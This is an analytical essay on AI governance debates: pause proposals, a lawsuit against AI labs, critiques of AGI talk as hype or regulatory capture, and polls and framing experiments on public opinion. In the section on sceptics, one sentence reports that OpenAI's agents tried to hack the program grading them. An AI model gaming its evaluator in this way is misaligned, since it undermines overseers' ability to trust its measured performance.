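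A long halt to training could also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers would resume with four times the computing power and could make several advances at once. An agreement that covered chips, as Khanna's bill would, could prevent this, but it would have to apply to far more than a handful of laboratories.

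Others distrust the people who would enforce the rules. A government that can halt a model within hours can also threaten to do so for political reasons, and Anthropic has already faced some official pressure. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and hearings are meant to limit that danger. They make abuse harder, but a 45-day suspension could still seriously damage a company whose rivals are only a few months behind.

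### A joint committee and a lawsuit

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes Congress needs a joint select committee on AI, with members from both chambers. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the potential threat from automated AI research as serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The idea is attractive because one bill is waiting in a Senate committee and another in two House committees. But a joint select committee has only the powers Congress gives it. In 2011 Congress created one to reduce the budget deficit and guaranteed its plan a quick vote, but the members failed to agree on a plan.

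On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

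Those laws allow a court to order a business to stop an unfair practice. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that any one company is acting unfairly, because the same executives claim that their own firms reduce the risk.

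The suit still puts the defendants in an uncomfortable position. A company that told the court its leaders had exaggerated would have to explain why its safety policies, and in Anthropic's case its prospectus, contain similar warnings. If it stood by their statements, it would concede part of the plaintiffs' case. A victory for the plaintiffs might also lead executives at other companies to say less about the risks they see.

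## Whether the talk is a sales strategy

The groups suing the AI companies treat the warnings of company leaders as admissions. Other critics treat the same warnings, and the promises that come with them, as advertising. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. "AGI" and related terms have no fixed meaning.
2. The people who use the terms most gain when others believe them.
3. The talk attracts money and shapes the rules.
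4. So the talk is a strategy for getting money and favourable rules.

A sales strategy could be a deliberate plan or only a habit that benefits the company. Andreu Belsunces's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes hype as something people use deliberately to reach economic and political goals. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett makes the weaker claim that AI companies' position tends to make them talk this way, whatever their leaders intend.

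### Vague terms and who gains from them

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traces how the definition of AGI shifted in a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first defined it as a system that does anything a person can do behind a computer, but better. After several changes, they ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio points out would include calculators and automatic telephone switchboards. Neither man was selling AI, so the example suggests that people are vague about AGI even without a commercial reason.

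Vague promises are useful for raising money. Belsunces argues that a company will find it hard to recover if a narrow promise fails, whereas a company that made a broad one can change its product or vocabulary and carry on. He calls promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date "deep hype", and nobody can check them today. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting investment. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI is, when it will arrive and whether it will end humanity.

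Belsunces bases this on statements by prominent people in the field, but he does not explain how he chose them, and almost any statement about AGI would fit his theory. In his account, an executive who says AGI is near creates urgency, and one who says it is far off avoids being held to a date. Promises excite investors, and warnings make the speaker look responsible. Belsunces also wrongly places the open letter of March 2023 six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, which was in May. His most convincing example is that Altman is also behind Worldcoin, which offers people a digital identity for an economy full of AI, so he is selling both the technology and a remedy for its effects.

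The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future technology will solve every problem, almost any present harm can seem acceptable. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' emissions by arguing that people are bad at coordinating on climate change and AGI has a better chance of solving it. Companies that offered technical fixes in the past had to show how their products would help. Schmidt's argument needs the same explanation, since an AI that designed a better battery would still depend on governments and companies to build and pay for it.

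AI Now exaggerates too. It writes that companies constantly say AGI is months or weeks away, but neither of the two documents it cites for this gives such a date. One is an essay in which Altman claims to know how to build AGI, and the other is a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

### Money, rules and the Senate hearings

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe AGI as a vague term that helps executives collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They say promises of AGI helped motivate both the Stargate data centres and the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son did say at the Stargate announcement that AGI was coming "very, very soon", but OpenAI had other reasons to want data centres. The Senate removed the ban despite having heard many of the same promises.

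*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) comes closer to showing how the talk affects lawmakers. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 and grouped the statements by theme. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but said that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

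Blumenthal could have picked up the idea anywhere, and he later went against the companies' wishes by co-sponsoring the bill that would make them submit to federal tests. The most extravagant estimate of AGI's value at the hearings, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the letter asking for a pause. Leach's claim that industry witnesses dominated is hard to check, because the study counts ten of them among 16 participants but elsewhere gives the number of people who testified as 21.

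### What a close reading can show

Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. He found four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption:** The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises leaders who talk about AGI like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
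- **Inevitability:** The writer presents AI as the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", as if nobody had chosen to pay for it.
- **Qualified acknowledgment:** The writer admits a risk but does not let it change the forecast. Altman answers worries about jobs by remarking that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability:** The writer makes his company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue.

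Barkett reasons that rivals with such different cultures would have written less alike if only personal style were involved, so their companies' position must explain part of the similarity. But he compared the two men only with each other. I. J. Good's 1965 paper also presented a superhuman machine as necessary to human survival, and Good had no AI company. To show that running an AI company leads people to use these rhetorical moves, researchers would have to find that people who don't run one use them less.

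Close reading can show what a text leaves out and what it encourages readers to assume, but not what the writer privately believed or whether readers were persuaded, which takes surveys or experiments. Barkett accepts that limit on what he can say about readers, and he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to make this kind of reading more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He listed the 19 executives and investors with the most power over AI, then coded 14 texts by the seven who had written most on the subject. Sentences that expressed excessive faith in technology or dismissed worries about it raised a text's score. Sentences that admitted risks or proposed non-technical remedies lowered it, and the stronger kinds of statement counted double.

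Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences calling technology the engine of progress, which count double, and four putting efficiency first, which count once. Per 1,000 words, that is three of the first kind and two of the second, so the text gains 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If both kinds counted once, it would gain 5, so the result depends partly on which ideas the researcher considers central.

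The texts varied widely, and five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged risks, and in all 13 the writer went on to justify the risk, play it down or offer a technical solution. Most practical writing also names a problem and then proposes a solution, so this pattern is limited evidence of a sales strategy. Pérez-Urbina reads Amodei's essay more favorably than Barkett does, classing it as "benign" optimism tempered by doubts that technology guarantees progress and by non-technical remedies. He also warns that his scores do not measure anyone's beliefs.

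Private remarks and choices that go against a speaker's interests are better evidence of motive. Some of this evidence supports the charge that AGI talk is a sales strategy. For example, an intelligence official concluded that Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese AGI project was a sales pitch. But in August 2026 Anthropic publicly claimed a smaller research speed-up than it privately thought plausible, which counts against the charge.

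According to Pérez-Urbina, 18 of his 19 leaders did not sign the 2023 letter, which called for them to pause their work for six months. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which called for no specific action from them. That fits the suspicion that executives prefer warnings that require little of them, though Amodei says he thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

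### Regulatory capture, from the left and the right

Critics on the left and the right both accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve their own interests. But the two sides expect the companies to want opposite things.

On the left, AI Now argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use. It also argues that warnings of extinction help the industry, because they make flawed products seem all-powerful and feed fears that China will get them first. On this view, companies talk about future AI to keep regulation weak now.

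Critics on the right charge that AI companies spread fear to get strict rules that small competitors cannot afford. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes a passage in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration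 in many areas.

The companies' lobbying fits neither version well.

| Version of the charge | What companies should want | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear keeps out small rivals | Strict rules that start-ups cannot afford | Altman's 2023 proposal for licences | OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 |
| Talk of the future keeps rules weak | Few binding rules, or rules the companies write | OpenAI's 2025 request for rules that would not slow it down | Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws |

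*Two versions of the regulatory capture charge, compared with what the companies lobbied for*

Leach records that when Altman proposed licences, he also asked senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source research. Licences would still have been a hurdle for any start-up that grew large enough to threaten OpenAI. But OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill of 2024, which would be surprising if the company wanted strict rules.

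Anthropic criticised the first version of SB 1047, and after amendments it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It supported the milder SB 53, whose thresholds exempt most start-ups, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups fits that law poorly. The left-wing version of the complaint fits Anthropic better in some respects, because SB 53 largely required what the company was already doing, and the company's leaked federal bill would have let evaluators certify themselves.

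Self-interest evidently affects which policies companies favour. IBM, which was not competing to build the largest models, asked the Senate to regulate only uses of AI. William Dally of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. But the companies have different interests, and there is little sign of a common plan.

### Believers with nothing to sell

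I. J. Good, Mark Gubrud and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out the main ideas before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies did not invent them to raise money, though they could still have adopted them for that purpose. AI Now cites the journalist Brian Merchant for the claim that AGI later became central to companies' marketing.

Many people outside the companies also take the ideas seriously. Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 letter, and Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google that year to warn of long-term risks. Late in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

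Academics can gain attention and grants from alarming forecasts. Sceptics also have something to sell. Hanna and Bender, for example, end their article by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude many of the best-informed participants on both sides of the debate.

Some people who warn about AI have put their own interests at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) attributes Anthropic's trouble with Sacks to its principles, though a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff. Critics of the industry have also suffered for speaking out. Google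 forced out Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. Accepting a personal risk is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people on either side can be wrong.

A speaker's motive does affect how much a claim tells us. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a company's research has sped up sharply. An independent auditor would report a speed-up with 90% probability if there had been one and 10% if there had not. A positive report should then raise our estimate to

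(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

The company's sales department would announce a speed-up with 90% probability whether or not it was real, so the announcement should leave our estimate at 30%. It would be a mistake to lower the estimate because a salesman made the claim.

### What sceptics expected and what happened

Other sceptics argue that the claims are false, whatever the motive. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech makes this case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version. Mueller attributes predictions of an AGI catastrophe to three fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence like a person's, that it would have human-like goals and an urge to survive, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited control over resources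 and institutions. He fears these mistakes will lead to overregulation and centralised control.

His objection about human-like goals applies only to arguments that assume AI will have them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them, and a system trained to get high scores could do that without any urge to survive. His point about control is stronger. No event in 2026 tested whether intelligence alone can overcome armies, laws and shortages of materials.

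Sceptics most often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Salvaggio reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% favoured designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. AI Now adds that 84% considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI. Salvaggio's title says that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, but these questions were about methods, not dates. A researcher who doubted current approaches could still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years.

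Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But for the full automation of every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that neither date is very reliable.

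The majority in the AAAI survey may still turn out to be right. By December 2026 no company had demonstrated a system that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, and developers had improved their models through reinforcement learning as well as scale. But progress since the survey has not been slow. The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam in the paper that introduced the test, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. In 2025 AI Now criticised companies for citing this and other "grandiosely named" tests, arguing that closed questions are a poor guide to promises such as curing cancer. AI has still not cured cancer, but it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, which was an open question.

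The claim that language models can only remix what people have already written has held up worst. AI Now repeated it in 2025, and Hanna and Bender described chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words. When a language model produces a new proof, it may well be recombining old ideas, but most mathematicians' proofs do that too.

Some sceptics argue instead that performance does not prove understanding, a claim no test score can refute. When Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traced their case to functionalism, a theory of mind that judges a machine by how it behaves. Salvaggio had earlier compared AI to a bridge, which can bear a load without understanding gravity. He is right about this, but employers and legislators mostly need to know whether an AI system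 will work reliably.

More limited predictions have done better. Gary Marcus told the Senate in May 2023 that AGI was not close, and more than three years later there was still no agreement that it had arrived. In the 2026 test of open-ended research, experts rejected both papers that AI agents wrote. Experts also still disagree widely about what comes next, as Kokotajlo's and Ege Erdil's forecasts for the years before 2029 show.

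Belsunces describes AGI as always just beyond reach, with dates that often move to suit funding and competition. But a forecast on his own list has not moved. In 2011, three years before Google bought his company, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He repeated that estimate in 2023, and the date is now about two years away.

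## What the words do to public understanding

The way people talk about AI may change what the public worries about, whatever the speakers intend. Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

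*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one version of the complaint about extinction warnings, which is that they increase hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and that more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from those harms.

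### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

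The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point and the rest staying where they were. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

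One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level, about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

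This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can give every risk a high rating, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

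Talk of extinction may not be a good way to alarm people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

### Changing a single word

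Other experiments change only what a system is called. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two of these, run before ChatGPT existed and mostly with people in Britain.

In the first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable than a "computer program" or "robot", more human-like than most of the other terms, and more competent than an "algorithm" or "machine learning". The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in controllability ratings and 18% in competence ratings. But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

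In the second, 622 people read about a decision by a manager or a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated customer-service staff. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but not significantly less than a "computer program". The "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating staff but the worst for assigning maintenance. Each combination of term and task had only about 44 participants, so a larger study might not reproduce such details.

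Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with "AGI" or "superintelligence". If these terms affect people as "artificial intelligence" did in the first experiment, they would make a system seem more capable and harder to control, which might increase both enthusiasm and fear.

Some kinds of framing change public support for AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. But when YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in three different ways in April 2023, support varied little. It was 58% with no introduction, 61% with an argument for the pause, and 60% with arguments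 on both sides.

### What people take the terms to mean

Many Americans associate AI with products they can already use. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey that asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. In an April YouGov survey, only 34% of respondents could identify "LLM" as "large language model", the technology behind chatbots. Even among people who used AI daily, only 41% could. There seems to be no equivalent test for "AGI".

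The Sentience Institute asked Americans in 2023 when AGI would arrive, without defining it. The median forecast was two years, compared with five for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. Researchers often use AGI and human-level AI to mean much the same thing, but many respondents probably took AGI to mean something less impressive. The equal forecasts for the other two terms suggest that people either saw little difference between them or expected one to follow the other almost immediately.

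In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the discussion from which people pick up such ideas. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring disputes: whether experts design AI's abilities or those abilities emerge from huge amounts of computation, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. "Superintelligence" probably sounds more threatening to someone who already thinks of AI as a mind. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames. Since they interviewed only professionals, their study is better evidence of how people in the field and the media talk than of what the public believes.

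In a Public First survey, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. Only 23% thought it was a good idea.

### What people want done

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults from the firm Bryson Gillette. The questions used the terms "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. The institute reported that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it without proper safeguards. That condition makes the claim easier to agree with, because even someone who expects excellent safeguards can think AI would be dangerous without them.

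AI companies do not appear to have published a comparable poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a newer poll, apparently by the same firm, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Pollsters who aren't campaigning also find widespread worry, and they use plainer words. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. AP-NORC's announcement of the results mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so people evidently don't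 need to see those words to be worried. The companies' warnings may still have influenced the answers, because several AI executives had called for a slowdown about two weeks before the poll.

That month, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for slower development could therefore cite different polls to claim public support.

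### Does talk of a race change minds?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, reports the best-known experiment on race framing. Three groups of Americans each read a different short news article. In one article, an official wanted the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to common humanity. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning but had little effect, so the result may depend partly on who gave the warning.

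Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares ways of talking about a race and cannot show the effect of hearing about one. It asked about military spending and cooperation with China. Whether race talk lowers support for regulation seems to be untested.

Polls give very different impressions of how much Americans care about the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests that the public broadly shares the White House's view. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules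 even if the United States might lose its lead. TIME reported in 2024 on a poll that used yet another wording, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority said yes |
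| AI Policy Institute, in TIME, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to enforce safety limits on every country, or build as fast as possible to outpace China? | 50% for safety limits, 23% for speed |

*Three ways of asking Americans about AI and China (questions paraphrased)*

These answers are compatible. Pew asks about leadership without naming a trade-off, so someone can call it very important and still want strict rules. Change Research makes people choose between the two. The AI Policy Institute's safety option lets the United States keep its advantage, which makes caution look like less of a sacrifice than it might be.

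In another poll, reported in Semafor, AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than being ahead of China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The poll was paid for by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, who have a direct interest in copyright.

### What reporters kept

Most people who heard about Anthropic's June essay on RSI will have heard about it from the press. Two articles published the next day show which of the essay's qualifications reporters kept: Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

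| Qualification in the essay | Nolan | Stokel-Walker |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not reached RSI | Kept | Kept |
| RSI is "not inevitable" | Left out | Quoted |
| The eightfold rise in code overstates productivity | Not beside the figure | Not beside the figure |
| The world should have the "option" to pause | Headline has Anthropic urging "a global pause" | Quoted |
| Laboratories must be able to verify that others have stopped | Left out | Kept |

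*What two articles kept of Anthropic's qualifications*

Nolan's article is more accurate than its headline because it mentions that other leading laboratories would have to stop too, but many people see only the headline.

A third article, eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, also gives the eightfold figure without the warning about overstatement. Anthropic is partly responsible, because it put the figure in its introduction and the warning much later, so a reporter who relied on the introduction would have missed the warning.

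The reporters also gave readers background and criticism that Anthropic had not. Nolan noted that in February the company had dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Stokel-Walker quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

In September an Associated Press explainer, republished as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), was more careful in its text than in the page's short title. The text explained that companies define RSI differently and that Claude was still doing its research under human supervision. Anthony Aguirre had called the move towards fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", but the short title omits the condition of full autonomy and applies his remark to RSI in general. It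 also identifies Aguirre only as a physics professor, so readers have to open the article to learn that he also runs the Future of Life Institute.

Estimating how often the press as a whole drops such qualifications would require a large sample of coverage, not just a handful of articles.

### Legislators

There is even less evidence about how these terms affect legislators. Surveys of officials' opinions, such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which covers 2022 and 2023, do not show which words changed those opinions.

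There is more evidence that politicians use the terms than that the terms persuade them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Senator Ted Cruz warned against "European-style regulations" when he announced his 2025 hearing on the AI race, but he may have opposed them anyway. Samm Sacks, the researcher who attended the Shanghai conference, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws is a large exception to that.

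A proper test would be to send legislators' offices versions of a briefing that differ only in whether they use "AGI", "frontier AI" or "AI", and record which versions staff follow up on. Political scientists have run similar experiments on other subjects.
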